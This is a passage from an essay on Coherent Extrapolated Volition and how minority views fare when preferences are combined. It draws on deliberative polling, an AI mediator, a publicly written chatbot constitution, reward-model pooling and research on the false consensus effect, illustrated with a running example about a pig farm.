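That should stop the AI from filling the universe with easily satisfied minds by itself, but a faction could still do something similar on purpose. If idealised Tom's side had a temporary majority, it could vote to create a trillion minds that share its views on farming, and from then on those minds' wishes would count in the same way as Ruth's.

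## What happens to individual views in real group procedures

Researchers have given ordinary people better information and time to discuss it, and have combined many people's opinions into one text or one AI model. These procedures are far weaker than CEV, and no one has ever consulted an idealised Ruth or Tom, but the results show what happened to people who started out in the minority.

Whoever runs such a procedure also has to pick a rule for combining individual views. In *Deliberative Technology for Alignment*, Konya, Turan and colleagues (2023) want powerful institutions and AI systems to follow the will of humanity, but they take no firm position on which rule is right.

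### A weekend of discussion

A deliberative poll comes fairly close to idealising people without combining their views. The organisers survey a random sample of the public, give them balanced information and time to discuss it, and then survey them again. Participants answer in private and don't have to reach a joint decision, so any difference between the two surveys is a change in individual opinions.

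*Is Deliberation an Antidote to Extreme Partisan Polarization?* (Fishkin, Siu and colleagues, 2021) describes a large American example, America in One Room. In September 2019, 526 registered voters gathered in Dallas for a long weekend to discuss immigration, the economy, health care, the environment and foreign policy. They talked in groups of about 13, led by moderators trained to hide their own opinions, and questioned panels of experts who disagreed with each other. They rated 47 policy proposals from 0 (strongly oppose) to 10 (strongly favour) before and after the weekend. A control group of 844 people answered the same questions without attending.

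Of the 47 proposals, 26 severely divided the parties, meaning that at least 15% of Democrats had chosen one end of the scale and at least 15% of Republicans the other, and most members of each party who took a position leaned the same way as its extremists. After the weekend, the parties' average ratings were closer on 22 of the 26. Fishkin and colleagues count 19 of those changes as statistically significant, including one where the gap did not shrink significantly but both parties ended up in favour. The control group's views hardly changed.

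The parties did not usually meet in the middle, as these average ratings show.

| Proposal | Democrats | Republicans | Gap |
|---|---|---|---|
| Admit fewer refugees | 3.3 → 2.4 | 7.1 → 4.7 | 3.8 → 2.3 |
| Raise the minimum wage to $15 an hour | 8.3 → 6.3 | 3.3 → 2.6 | 5.1 → 3.8 |
| Give every newborn a government bond | 6.8 → 3.5 | 2.7 → 1.4 | 4.1 → 2.2 |
| Adopt a Green New Deal | 8.1 → 7.9 | 3.5 → 3.0 | 4.6 → 5.0 |

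Democrats became more opposed to cutting refugee numbers, and the gap narrowed only because Republicans moved more than twice as far in the same direction. Both parties became less favourable to the minimum wage and bond proposals, and Democrats moved further. Democratic support for the bond fell from 62% to 21%. Someone who came to Dallas caring mainly about the bond would have found few other supporters by the end of the weekend, although polarisation on it had fallen by the researchers' measure.

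People with opposite politics often moved the same way after the same discussion, which gives some support to the idea that views converge. But they might have moved together because the briefing papers or the experts leaned that way, though advisers with opposing views had checked the papers for balance.

People who had started at 0 or 10 moved towards the middle, on average, on all 26 proposals. Some of that would happen without any discussion, because a person at 10 can only stay there or come down. But the change was significantly larger than in the control group on every proposal. It was also uneven, with the strongest Republican supporters of cutting refugee numbers falling from 10 to 6.5 and the strongest Democratic opponents rising only from 0 to 0.7. Ruth, who has strong views, couldn't tell in advance which of these groups she would resemble.

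One result should encourage her. Opinion moved sharply in favour of undocumented immigrants, even though the sample included only registered voters and so contained none of them. Support among Republicans for making them leave before they could apply to live in the country legally fell from 79% to 40%. Pigs would also be absent from a deliberative poll. However, many participants had undocumented relatives or acquaintances and could speak about them from experience, while few voters could do the same for pigs.

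### Group statements drafted by a language model

Researchers at Google DeepMind built an AI mediator called the Habermas Machine, named after the philosopher Jürgen Habermas, who proposed that rational people deliberating under ideal conditions would come to agree. Tessler, Bakker and colleagues (2024), in *AI can help humans find common ground in democratic deliberation*, tested it in experiments with 5,734 people in the United Kingdom.

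In a typical session, about five people each wrote a private paragraph on a question such as whether to lower the voting age to 16. One language model drafted possible group statements, and a second predicted how each person would rank them. The system used those predictions to simulate a ranked-choice election and showed the group the leading drafts. The participants ranked these drafts themselves, criticised the winner in writing, and then ranked a revised set.

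To compare the machine with human mediators, the researchers recruited 75 groups of six and made one member of each group the mediator. These mediators were not professionals, but they were trained and offered a bonus if the others preferred their statement. The others chose the machine's statement 56% of the time and the human's 44%, a modest lead for the machine. Outside raters found the machine's statements clearer and better at capturing the majority's view, but saw no significant difference in whether they included the minority's. The preference for the machine is therefore not evidence that it treated dissenters better than a person would have.

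The critiques helped dissenters. Tessler and colleagues used software that converts text into numbers to place every opinion and group statement on a line from disagreement to agreement. In split groups, the minority made up 29% of members on average. Minority opinions had a weight of 0.29 in the first statements, in proportion to their numbers, and 0.36 in the revised ones. Participants overall chose the revised statement over the first one 64% to 68% of the time.

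Suppose the majority's opinion sits at 1 on this line and the minority's at −1. The first statement is at 0.71 − 0.29 = 0.42, and the revised one at 0.64 − 0.36 = 0.28. The critiques moved the statement a third of the way to neutral, but it still favours the majority. If Ruth and four neighbours discussed closing Tom's farm, she would have good reason to write a critique. The group might then produce a statement that dwelt on the treatment of pigs but still recommended keeping the farm open.

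Participants' own opinions also changed. In the first set of groups, the share whose members all took the same side rose from 23% to 39%. Members of other groups read each other's opinions without receiving a group statement, and those groups didn't become more united. In groups that began divided, the majority grew in 29% to 32% of discussions and the minority in 20% to 26%. CEV's clause about people who "grow up farther together" could similarly shrink a minority somewhat before anyone combines the results. That might be harmless if majorities tend to have the better arguments, but the experiment did not test whether they do.

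People with minority views sometimes won others over. In a trial with 200 people chosen to represent the UK population, support for making it easier for asylum seekers to enter the country rose from 39% to 51%. Opinion on Brexit did not change.

These were small groups, and CEV would have to include billions of people. *Can AI mediation improve democratic deliberation?*, a later essay about the machine, warns that seeking everyone's endorsement in a much larger group might produce short, bland statements. It suggests dividing 1,000 residents among 100 virtual tables of ten, finding common ground at each table, and then combining the tables' statements ten at a time. If 100 of the residents wanted to close the farm and the organisers spread them evenly, there would be one at each table. If every table left out views held by only one member, the next round would not include theirs. If the same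 100 people sat together at ten tables, their ten statements would all favour closing it. The essay recommends the method partly because people could inspect the statements at each level, so Ruth could at least find out where her view had disappeared.

The essay also points out that designers could change the voting rule to give minorities more influence. The weight of 0.36 is therefore specific to one design, and a later version of the same machine could easily give Ruth's views more or less weight.

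### A chatbot's rules written by the public

Anthropic, the company that makes the Claude language models, trains them partly with a "constitution", a written list of principles that its staff originally compiled. In 2023, it worked with the Collective Intelligence Project to have members of the public write one instead. *Collective Constitutional AI* (Huang, Liao et al., 2024) reports that the project recruited 1,002 American adults who had some familiarity with generative AI and roughly matched the population in age, gender, income and region. Participants used the online platform Polis to vote on short statements about how a chatbot should behave, and could add their own after 30 votes. Moderators cut the 1,127 contributions to 275 by removing duplicates, nonsense, offensive remarks and anything they considered irrelevant or impossible to implement.

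Polis then sorted the participants by their voting patterns and found two groups, one nearly twice the size of the other. Each statement received a score:

score = (share of group A that agrees) × (share of group B that agrees)

If 95% of the larger group and 60% of the smaller group had agreed with a statement, it would have scored 0.57. The team's final cut-off was 0.723, so the statement would have failed even though about 83% of all participants agreed with it. A statement with equal support in both groups needed about 85% in each. At least half of the statements scored below the cut-off.

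The team based the cut-off largely on the length of Anthropic's existing constitution, rather than on how much agreement a rule ought to need. They counted 95 distinct ideas in that constitution and accepted the highest-scoring public statements until they had the same number, because they expected training to go more smoothly with a similar document. If Anthropic's staff had written a longer constitution, the public one would have included more disputed statements. The published version of the public constitution had 75 principles (Anthropic, 2023).

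*Alignment as Jurisprudence* (2026) describes the process as a kind of majority rule. This is broadly fair, although the score did stop the larger group from overriding the smaller one. A minority had this protection only if Polis identified it as a group. Suppose 10% of participants share Ruth's objection to the rule "The AI should give recipes without mentioning how animals live", and everyone else supports it. If the objectors are spread evenly across the two groups, the rule scores 0.9 × 0.9 = 0.81 and passes. If Polis had identified them as a third group, the same votes would have given a score of 1 × 1 × 0 = 0, and the rule would have failed.

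When the two recognised groups disagreed, the team left out both sides' statements, much as CEV would. Anthropic's *Collective Constitutional AI*, a post about the experiment, gives two examples. One was that the AI should put the common good ahead of individual preferences or rights, and the other was that it should put personal responsibility and individual liberty ahead of collective welfare.

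But a chatbot still has to answer when a user asks about liberty and the common good. Anthropic trained one model on the public's constitution and another on the company's own, then compared how the models and different groups of Americans answered opinion surveys. Both models' answers were slightly closer to liberals' than to conservatives', so leaving divisive principles out of the public's constitution had not produced a model without political leanings.

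The public model did as well as the other on tests of language and mathematics, and showed less bias on a test of social stereotypes. But Huang and colleagues had no direct measure of how closely a model follows its constitution, and *C3AI* (2025) notes that nobody had yet investigated how far such a model follows any particular principle. Ruth could therefore win the vote on a principle about animals without it making much difference to the model.

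### Pooling raters who disagree

Most people whose judgements shape a chatbot never vote on a constitution. In reinforcement learning from human feedback, a common training method, raters pick the better of two replies. A "reward model" learns to give higher scores to the replies that raters prefer, and developers train the chatbot to produce replies that score highly. The usual reward model gives each reply a single score, however much the raters disagree about it.

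Siththaranjan, Laidlaw and Hadfield-Menell (2023), in *Distributional Preference Learning*, worked out what this single score represents when there is "hidden context", meaning anything that affects people's ratings but is missing from the reward model's data, such as who the rater is. They proved that, given unlimited comparisons between randomly chosen pairs, the standard method ranks replies by their Borda count, the average probability that a rater prefers a reply to another. This gives the same ranking as the points system described earlier.

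Their main example is a chatbot that advises high-school students on applying to college. Most of its users come from well-off families and would rather not read about the Pell Grant, which is aid for students from low-income families. Suppose that 80% of users are well off and that the chatbot has three possible replies, which are worth the following amounts to well-off and low-income students.

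| Reply | Worth to well-off students (80%) | Worth to low-income students (20%) | Average worth | Average share of comparisons won |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Essay advice | 3 | 3 | 3 | 90% |
| List of deadlines | 2 | 2 | 2 | 40% |
| Pell Grant information | 1 | 50 | 10.8 | 20% |

The grant information has by far the highest average worth, but it wins only 20% of its comparisons with either of the other replies. The reward model therefore ranks it last, and the chatbot learns in training to leave it out. Even if the information were worth 5,000 to a low-income student, the comparisons and the ranking would be the same, because a rater can report only which reply she prefers, not that the information might decide whether she can afford college.

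Pooling does not always go wrong like this. Siththaranjan and colleagues show that the ranking will normally match the one by average worth if disagreement between raters works like random noise that affects every reply equally. The damage also comes only from differences between people that the reward model can't see. If a student writes that her family is poor, the model can learn that grant information is a good answer to her. A chatbot can give Ruth bean recipes and Tom pork recipes once it knows who is asking, but it can't satisfy them both about whether Tom should be raising pigs.

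A better method of learning from comparisons would not fully solve this. Siththaranjan and colleagues prove that comparisons alone do not always contain enough information to recover average worth. Raters can also have an incentive to misreport their preferences under a Borda count, for example by putting a popular rival to their favourite in last place.

A developer can detect that raters disagree. Siththaranjan and colleagues trained reward models to estimate a range of scores for each reply, and tested them on data in which some raters had chosen the more helpful reply and others the more harmless one. On prompts designed to trick a chatbot into harmful answers, a standard reward model scored the harmful answer above the safe one 25% of the time. One of the new models did so 13% of the time when the researchers judged each reply by the bottom of its range, and it was only slightly worse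 at recognising helpful replies.

Ruth would benefit from a similar rule if it marked down replies that people like her would hate. But the researchers warn that catering to whoever has the most extreme preferences could be dangerous.

### Satisfied participants and lasting changes

Participants in these procedures often liked the results. In the Habermas Machine experiments, participants said after two thirds of the discussions that the final group statement expressed their current perspective better than their own original paragraph did. Yet after 60% of the discussions, they reported no change in their view. Some people must therefore have preferred the group's statement while believing that their view had not changed. The machine may have expressed that view better than they had. Tessler and colleagues point out that a person may also endorse a statement because it seems to be the outcome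 of a fair process, without fully agreeing with it.

Ruth could sincerely endorse the statement "Most of us are content to eat pork, but some of us think it is a grave wrong, and we should all take that seriously." It describes the neighbourhood accurately and is respectful to her. But it would not close any farms, so her endorsement wouldn't show whether the outcome met even the acceptability standard.

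It is also unclear how long the effects of deliberation last. Fishkin and colleagues found in later surveys that some effects of the Dallas weekend had faded, though participants' voting intentions still differed greatly from the control group's more than a year later. The educational site PolicyEd (2022) goes further and asks students why the participants ultimately returned to their old views. Participants were best informed on the Sunday they left Dallas, but the opinions they held a year later had lasted through ordinary life, including time with people who had not attended. An AI trying to idealise their values would have to decide which set of opinions came closer to what they really wanted. If it consulted people only at the end of deliberation, it might act on views that few of them would have kept.

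A weekend is also too short to test whether people's deepest values survive. Most of the proposals in Dallas were about means. Democrats who turned against some of the expensive proposals worried about the national debt, but may have cared as much as ever about the families the money was supposed to help.

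## Why people expect other minds to share their values, and when that is reasonable

To guess what Tom would want if he knew everything relevant about pigs, Ruth has to imagine an idealised Tom, and the only mind she knows from the inside is her own. Psychological research on how people guess what ordinary minds are like gives her some reason to distrust her guess, but also some reason not to discard it.

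### Galton's survey and the typical mind fallacy

Scott Alexander's *Generalizing From One Example* describes a dispute among scholars in the late nineteenth century over whether people really see pictures in their minds or only talk as if they do. The scientist Francis Galton settled it with detailed surveys. About 3% of people could form no mental images, about 5% had images as clear as sight, and the rest fell in between. Many people had assumed that everyone else was like them, and those without images thought the others were taking a figure of speech too far.

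Alexander's former professor David Berman called this mistake the *typical mind fallacy*, which means assuming that other minds work like one's own. Alexander noticed something similar with temperament. As a child he liked to read alone, but other children kept dragging him into rough games. He thought they were bullies, because he would only have interrupted someone's reading to annoy them. They assumed he wanted to play but was too shy. Years later, he asked a housemate to be quieter and she told him to mellow out. He told her much the same about dust, without realising that she might need tidiness as badly as he needed quiet.

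In these stories, people mistook a difference between minds for malice, shyness or fussiness. Ruth could similarly take Tom's calm on slaughter day for callousness, and Tom could take her distress for squeamishness. Galton studied an ability rather than a value, but values may depend on abilities. If Ruth cares about pigs partly because she vividly pictures a frightened one, she may expect anyone who learned the facts to picture it too, although some people would form no mental image at all.

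Alexander also suggests how the mistake arises. People predict how someone will react by imagining their own reaction and adjusting for the differences they know about. This often works, but it fails when there is a difference they don't know about. When Alexander became a schoolteacher, he tried the creative lessons he would have loved as a pupil, but they failed, and the methods he had hated worked much better.

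### The sandwich-board study

Ross, Greene and House measured this tendency in *The "False Consensus Effect"* (1977). An experimenter asked 80 Stanford students, who had volunteered for a study of "communication techniques", to walk around campus for half an hour wearing a large sandwich board and record how many people commented on it. The board read "Eat at Joe's" for half of the students and "Repent" for the others. Students could refuse and still get credit for taking part. After choosing in private, each student estimated how many others would agree to wear the board.

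| Sign | Students who agreed | Estimate by those who agreed | Estimate by those who refused |
|---|---|---|---|
| Eat at Joe's | 70% | 61% | 43% |
| Repent | 50% | 64% | 23% |
| Both signs | 60% | 62% | 33% |

Whichever choice they made, students thought most of their peers would do the same. This is an example of the *false consensus effect*, in which people who hold a view or make a choice give higher estimates of how common it is than people who don't.

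The definition compares two groups' estimates with each other, not with the truth. The students who agreed to wear "Eat at Joe's" showed the effect even though they underestimated how many others would agree. A person can also show the effect while knowing that she is in a small minority. Ross and colleagues give the example of someone who walks a tightrope between skyscrapers. He knows that few people would join him, but he finds it less strange than the rest of us do. If Ruth thinks 30% of people would close the pig farms tomorrow and Tom thinks 10% would, they show the effect even though both know she would lose a vote.

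People in a minority can be much less accurate when they guess how many others agree with them. In another of the studies, students imagined a class that had to vote on whether to write term papers alone or in teams of three. The 80% who chose to write alone guessed that 67% would make the same choice. The 20% who preferred teams guessed that 54% would agree with them. The majority underestimated its support by 13 percentage points, while the minority overestimated its support by 34.

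The students also rated the personalities of people who had supposedly agreed or refused to wear the board. Students who had refused drew stronger conclusions about the character of someone who agreed than of someone who refused, while students who had agreed made little distinction between the two. Ross and colleagues suggest that people see a choice like their own as a natural response to the situation, and a different choice as a sign that the person is unusual in some way. Ruth could easily see Tom's view as a quirk of his character, and so expect it to disappear under idealisation, once he understands himself better.

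Other researchers have found the effect many times. *False Consensus Effect*, a textbook chapter by Zubrod, Berkessel and Kolozsvári, reports that a 1985 meta-analysis by Mullen and others combined 115 tests from 23 studies and found a moderate effect. The chapter also describes a 2024 study by Furnas and LaPira of unelected political elites, including lobbyists and journalists. The elites' perceptions of public opinion followed their own views, although many of them need to understand it for their work. The effect also appears in everyday matters. In a demonstration on the blog Data Colada, 42% of people had bought laundry detergent. Buyers thought 69% of other people had bought it, and non-buyers thought 29% had.

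Ross and colleagues offer several explanations. People spend most of their time with others like themselves, so they generalise from a biased sample. For example, Alexander and his friends were shocked by a survey in which about two thirds of high-school students had cheated on tests and a third had shoplifted, because nobody they knew had done either. People also think of their own choice more easily than the alternative, and they may want to believe that their choices are normal.

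Another explanation is that people interpret the same question differently. A student who imagined strangers laughing at him would refuse to wear the board and expect others to refuse, while a student who imagined a pleasant walk would agree and expect others to agree. *Differential construal and the false consensus effect* (1990) supports this, since the effect tended to be larger for questions that left more room for interpretation. Questions about values often leave a lot of room. If someone asks whether most people oppose cruelty to pigs, Ruth and Tom will both say yes, but Ruth is thinking of an ordinary farm and Tom of a man beating a pig with a stick.

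### Idealising other people by imagining oneself

Ruth could make the same mistake about Tom's idealised self. To predict Tom as he is, she starts from her own reactions and adjusts for the differences she knows about. He grew up on a farm, he needs the income from pork, and he has never read about how intelligent pigs are. To idealise him, she then imagines that he has read the research on pigs, set aside his financial interest, and reflected on how his childhood shaped him. Each of these steps undoes one of her adjustments, so she is left with a well-informed version of herself and concludes that Tom would want to close the farm, as she would.

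Tom can do this too. He starts from his own reactions and adjusts for Ruth's suburban childhood, the films she saw about talking pigs, and her lack of experience working with animals. He then imagines her spending ten years on a farm and thinking calmly about what she saw there, and concludes that she would be happy to eat bacon. Both of them have imagined where everyone's reflection would lead and concluded that it would lead to their own values, much as people tend to expect later generations to agree with them.

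This extension to idealised minds is an inference from the research. Ross and colleagues asked students what their peers were like or would do, but did not ask what those peers would value after learning everything relevant and thinking it over.

But there is reason to suspect that the error would be at least as large for idealised minds. An idealised person is much harder to picture than a student with a sandwich board, and the effect seems to grow when people have to fill in more details themselves. Predictions about idealised minds also can't be checked, whereas Ross's students could have found out how many people really wore the board. When Ruth learns that most people disagree with her about pigs, she can attribute this to ignorance and still predict that they would agree with her if they were better informed.

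Someone may be right to expect idealised people to agree more than people do now, because some disagreements come from mistakes that idealisation would remove. But she would need a further reason to assume that they would agree with her.

### What wiser people would supposedly think

A LessWrong discussion shows how easily people assume that other minds share their values, and how they can argue about that assumption productively. Brian Tomasik, who cares above all about preventing suffering, wrote the essay *CEV: a utilitarian critique* (2013), which Pablo Stafforini posted for him. Tomasik worried that humanity's extrapolated volition might preserve or even spread wild animal suffering, because some people want nature left alone and others want to spread life through the galaxy.

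The commenter JGWeissman doubted this. He asked how many people really had such wishes, and how much those wishes came from confusion or from never having faced the scale of the suffering. He pointed out that CEV would give people what they would want if they were smarter and knew more, not what they say they want now.

Stafforini replied that whatever unpleasant thing people want, defenders of CEV can always escape the objection by saying that people wouldn't want it if they were wiser. But "a reason has to be provided" for thinking that more intelligence or knowledge would change people's minds in that direction.

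JGWeissman replied, fairly, that he had given part of a reason. If people defend wild nature only because they have never thought about how much animals suffer there, more information might well change their minds. Tomasik thought this was false of some of them, since certain ecologists had considered the suffering at length and still wanted to preserve nature as it is. Most of the environmentalists he spoke to also accepted that animals suffered greatly, but thought this was all right because it was natural. JGWeissman suspected they were really afraid that ecosystems would collapse if people interfered, a danger that better technology might remove. By then they were disagreeing about what particular people believed and why, which someone could investigate.

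JGWeissman then suggested that if people who have learned to reason well tend to give up the wish to leave nature alone, that wish would have little influence on CEV. But he acknowledged that people who never had the wish might be more likely to study rationality in the first place. Tomasik agreed that the label "rational" tends to pick out people who are already more utilitarian than average, and said that he and his readers could easily overlook other people's intuitions in their own "bubbles".

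JGWeissman proposed separating these explanations by teaching better reasoning to people who want nature left alone and seeing whether they still want it afterwards. This is a good test, and Schwitzgebel, Cokelet and Singer's classes on eating meat were a similar one. The classes moved opinion in Ruth's direction but didn't persuade most of the students.

Other commenters gave weaker reasons or none. Peter Wildeford, who cares about farmed animals, admitted that few people shared his priorities. He hoped that CEV would let this minority win, though he didn't quite know how. Ben Pace argued that people can be mistaken about what they really want. DanArmak replied that this is almost no evidence that they would all want the same thing if they were not mistaken.

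Ruth can test her reasons by asking whether Tom could use them unchanged. If her only argument is that wiser people would agree with her, he can say the same. But she might argue that he raises pigs because he thinks they hardly notice how they live, and that the evidence shows they notice a great deal. He can't make a matching argument unless he finds a false belief that her view depends on. Her argument could still fail, because he might learn the truth and keep raising pigs, but she isn't just assuming that he would end up thinking like her.

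### Dawes's defence

Even without an argument of this kind, Ruth has a little evidence about other people, because she is a person herself. The psychologist Robyn Dawes argued that people often reason soundly when they generalise from themselves. If a view is common, any given person is more likely to hold it, and because correlation works in both directions, finding that one person holds it, even if that person is you, is a sign that it is common (Dawes 1999).

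Krueger and Clement (1994), in *The Truly False Consensus Effect*, explain the mathematics. Suppose Ruth wants to know how many people hold a certain view and has no information at all, so she treats every share from 0 to 100% as equally likely. On average, she expects half of people to hold it. Then she notices that she holds it herself. A population in which 80% hold the view is four times as likely to give a randomly chosen member that view as a population in which 20% do. She should therefore weight each possible share, p, by p itself. Her new expectation is

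(average of p²) ÷ (average of p) = (1/3) ÷ (1/2) = 2/3

More generally, if k out of n randomly chosen people hold the view, she should expect the share in a large population to be

(k + 1) / (n + 2)

If her own case is her only evidence, k and n are both 1, and she would expect a share of 2/3. Someone who did not hold the view would have k = 0 and would expect 1/3.

These figures are close to the estimates in the sandwich-board study, where students who agreed to wear the board guessed 62% and those who refused guessed 33%. At least one group was wrong, but if the students knew nothing else about their peers, both groups could have reasoned well from the evidence they had.

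The defence becomes much weaker once Ruth knows something about other people. Suppose she asks 20 people, chosen at random, whether it is wrong to raise pigs for slaughter, and 4 of them say yes. If she leaves herself out, she should expect 5/22 of the population to agree, or about 23%. If she includes herself, there are 5 yeses out of 21, and she should expect 6/23, or about 26%. Her own opinion raises her estimate by only about three points. Tom, who hears the same 20 answers and adds his own no, should expect 5/23, or about 22%. After a thousand answers, their estimates should differ by about a tenth of a point.

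All this depends on choosing the people at random. If Ruth asked 20 members of her animal-rights group and 18 said yes, the formula would give 20/23, or 87%, which would be a poor guide to anyone outside the group.

Dawes's argument gives Ruth less help with idealised people. She could apply it directly if she knew what her own idealised self valued, because idealised Ruth is one member of idealised humanity. But she knows only her starting values. Suppose she is 80% sure that her concern for pigs would survive idealisation, and has no other evidence about idealised people. Then she should expect the share of them who care as she does to be

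0.8 × 2/3 + 0.2 × 1/3 = 0.6

If she is only 50% sure about her idealised self, the answer is one half, which she would have guessed without consulting her values. Even if she were certain, her own case would justify an estimate of at most two thirds. She needs other evidence to conclude that nearly everyone would come to agree with her.

### Giving oneself too much weight

People could follow Dawes's reasoning, or they could just assume that others are like them and sometimes reach a similar answer by luck. Krueger and Clement tried to tell these apart by giving people more information. They called the part of the false consensus effect that statistics cannot justify the "truly false consensus effect", and measured it by checking whether a person overestimates agreement more for statements she accepts than for statements she rejects.

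In Krueger and Clement's first experiment, 122 students said whether they agreed with 40 statements such as "I like poetry", then estimated how many adults would agree with each. On all 40, the students who agreed gave a higher average estimate than those who disagreed. Krueger and Clement had warned some students about this bias, shown others the correct figure after each estimate, and done both for a third group. The average gap between the estimates of those who agreed and those who disagreed was about 13 points among students who got neither and 9 points among those who got both, a difference that was not statistically significant.

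The experiment also gives Dawes some support. The students were poor at judging which statements were popular. The correlation between their estimates and the true figures was only 0.07, and it fell to 0.01 when Krueger and Clement controlled for the students' own answers. So the students owed what little accuracy they had to generalising from themselves.

But students with unusual opinions generalised from themselves just as much as students with typical ones, so they tended to show more of the unjustified bias. Ruth already has good evidence that her opinions about animals are unusual, so she should rely on them less than most people rely on theirs when she guesses what others think.

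In the second experiment, 97 students considered the statement "Criticism or scolding hurts me terribly". Each then learned how one other student, supposedly chosen at random, had answered. That answer should have counted as much as the student's own, but the student's own answer made a difference of about 21 points to the final estimate, and the other student's less than 10. The students expected the other person to generalise from his own answer, but didn't correct for doing the same themselves.

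In the third experiment, Krueger and Clement described the original sandwich board study to 222 students and asked how many people they thought had agreed to wear the sign. The students then imagined meeting some of the participants by chance, first one, then three, then twenty, all of whom had agreed. After hearing about twenty, the students who would have worn the sign themselves estimated that 67% of participants had agreed, and those who would have refused estimated 52%. Dawes's formula gives 96% and 91%, so the two groups' estimates should have been about 4 points apart rather than 15.

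Some of this may have been sensible caution. The twenty people were imaginary, and a student might reasonably doubt that all of them would agree to walk around campus under the word "Repent". A student who initially expected most people to refuse could also justify a lower estimate than the formula gives. But this caution would not justify giving one's own answer so much weight. For that, students would have to distrust the sample, and people are often too quick to distrust samples that contradict them. Krueger and Clement give the example of President George H. W. Bush, who trailed in most polls before the 1992 election and said that some of them "have to be nutty".

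The problem arises partly because people learn too little from samples of any kind. Another 97 students imagined drawing chips from an urn and estimated what percentage were blue. After 20 blue chips in a row, they guessed 84%, while the formula gives 95%. They still learned more from the chips than the other students learned from people.

To avoid this error, Ruth should treat her own opinion as a single data point. When someone has read as much about pigs as she has and come to a different view, that person's opinion is about as good evidence as her own of what informed people conclude. This is hard in practice because she remembers all the arguments that persuaded her, and she can always suspect that the other person read less carefully.

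### False uniqueness

People can also make the opposite mistake. LessWrong's entry on the typical mind fallacy describes an "atypical mind fallacy", the belief that nobody else thinks as one does. Psychologists study a related pattern called *false uniqueness*, in which people who hold a view give lower estimates of how common it is than people who do not hold it. One explanation is that people like to feel special when they do something admirable, but *False Consensus About False Consensus* (Galesic, Olsson and Rieskamp, 2013) notes that the evidence for this is inconsistent.

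Ruth might have a different reason to underestimate her support. She sees what other people buy and concludes that they don't care about pigs. In the 2013 discussion, the commenter Mestroyer argued that most people care more about animals than their behaviour suggests, because meat is tasty and convenient and the suffering is out of sight. If he is right, more people than Ruth expects might join her once they had good substitutes for pork and saw how farms worked. Tom could underestimate her support too, since Ross and colleagues point out that people on both sides of a question can misjudge support for a view in the same direction.

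Galesic and colleagues found that the same characteristic can show either false consensus or false uniqueness, depending on how researchers word the question. They asked 104 people about ten characteristics, including whether they smoked, believed in God or had lacked money for food in the past year. For each characteristic, some participants then estimated how many people had it, others estimated how many did not, and the rest estimated both. People who had lacked money for food seemed to think this was rarer than others did when they estimated how many people had experienced it, but more common than others did when they estimated how many had not.

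Galesic and colleagues propose that people estimate how common a view is by recalling acquaintances who hold it, and that they miss some. Suppose Ruth opposes pig farming, as do 30% of her acquaintances and 30% of Tom's, and everyone else they know accepts it. Both recall only four fifths of whichever group the question mentions. Asked how many people oppose pig farming, Ruth says 24%. Asked how many accept it, Tom says 56%, which implies that 44% oppose it. Ruth appears to underestimate how common her own view is. If they swap questions, her answer implies that 44% oppose it and his is 24%, so she appears to overestimate it, even though only the questions have changed.

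People's acquaintances tend to resemble them. If 40% of Ruth's acquaintances oppose pig farming and only 20% of Tom's do, they will show a 20-point false consensus effect even if they remember everyone perfectly. The participants' estimates for the whole country closely followed what they reported about their own acquaintances.

This doesn't overturn the earlier research, because the two kinds of question psychologists usually ask both tended to produce false consensus here too. But it means Ruth can't correct her estimate by subtracting a standard amount for bias. She would do better to find out what randomly chosen people think, and how their opinions change when they learn more about pigs. Tom could accept the results of such a study as evidence, since it wouldn't depend on either of them guessing what the other thinks.

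## Biases that make people expect change to go their way

Ruth could learn from a good survey how many people oppose pig farming today. To predict what an idealisation procedure would do, she also has to guess how their views would change and whether hers would change too. Someone who knows exactly how common her view is can still be wrong about how opinion will change, so this mistake is separate from the false consensus effect.

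### Expecting other people to come round

Rogers, Moore and Norton (2017) coined the term *belief in a favourable future* for the expectation that other people's views will move towards one's own. They asked 254 Americans for their opinions on nine topics, from abortion and climate change to basketball and soft drinks, and then asked how other people's opinions would change over the next one to twenty years. Depending on the topic, 64% to 91% predicted a change in their own favour.

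These figures may exaggerate the bias, because the researchers' 50% baseline assumes that opinion has no predictable trend. If opinion is moving in a direction that most participants like, most of them will correctly predict a change in their favour. Comparing people on opposite sides is more informative, since they are predicting the same future. Among participants who wanted abortion to be easier to get, 91% expected support for easier access to grow, compared with 47% of those who wanted it to be harder. The second group was almost evenly split, so its members were probably influenced by what they knew of the trend as well as by their own wishes.

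In another experiment, 602 workers on an online survey site estimated how many participants supported Donald Trump and how many workers would support him a year later.

| Participants | Estimated support now | Expected support in a year |
|---|---|---|
| Trump's supporters | 49% | 57% |
| Trump's detractors | 37% | 29% |

The two groups' estimates were 12 points apart for the present and 28 points apart for the following year. Whatever the true figure for that following year was, their forecasts were wrong by at least 14 points on average. The two errors add up to 28 points if the true figure was between the forecasts of 29% and 57%, and to more if it was outside that range.

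Rogers also promised participants a small bonus that would depend on Trump's support a year later. A randomly chosen half, who would earn more if his support rose, predicted a rise of about 8%. The other half, who would earn more if it fell, predicted a fall of about 10%. Standing to gain a few cents from a change seems to have made people expect it, and Ruth has much more at stake.

Rogers attributes the bias partly to *naive realism*, the belief that one sees the world as it is. People who believe this expect reasonable people to agree with them and assume that anyone who disagrees is uninformed, irrational or biased. In Harvard Kennedy School's *Paralysis through optimism*, he says partisans often seem to think they are so obviously right that everyone else will eventually notice.

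CEV could encourage this mistake more than an ordinary forecast does, because it idealises people by removing their ignorance and irrationality and reducing their bias. If Ruth attributes Tom's opinion of pig farming to ignorance, bad reasoning and self-interest, this idealisation seems to guarantee that he will end up agreeing with her.

The bias was stronger when people thought their preference was objectively correct. Rogers asked 277 people whether they preferred Apple's or Android's phone software. Some then wrote a few sentences about why a sensible person might make the same choice, and the rest wrote about why a sensible person might choose the rival. Afterwards, 85% of those who had defended their own choice expected it to be the more popular one in five years. Among those who had defended the rival, 70% expected their own choice to be more popular. The exercise may have worked by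 bringing different arguments to mind rather than changing how objective the choice seemed. Either way, Ruth might reduce the bias by writing down the best case she can think of for pig farming before she predicts what idealised Tom would want.

The evidence from outside the United States is more mixed. In surveys in China, Japan, the Netherlands and Britain, 62% of participants expected most of their fellow citizens to share their political leaning in 20 years, compared with about 33% if they had guessed at random among the three options. But in the Netherlands, people's own politics had no statistically significant relation to their forecasts. The question also asked only about future views, so someone who thinks most people already agree with her could give the same answer without expecting anyone to change.

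People who expect opinion to move their way often expect policy to follow. Rogers found that 96% of them expected this for marijuana and same-sex marriage, where most participants thought that policy responds to public opinion. The figure was 57% for military spending and government surveillance, where fewer participants thought so. An AI built to do what everyone would want would respond to opinion about as closely as any policy could. So Ruth might hope that people will come to agree with her, expect a good outcome as a result, and forget that the outcome also depends on the combination rule.

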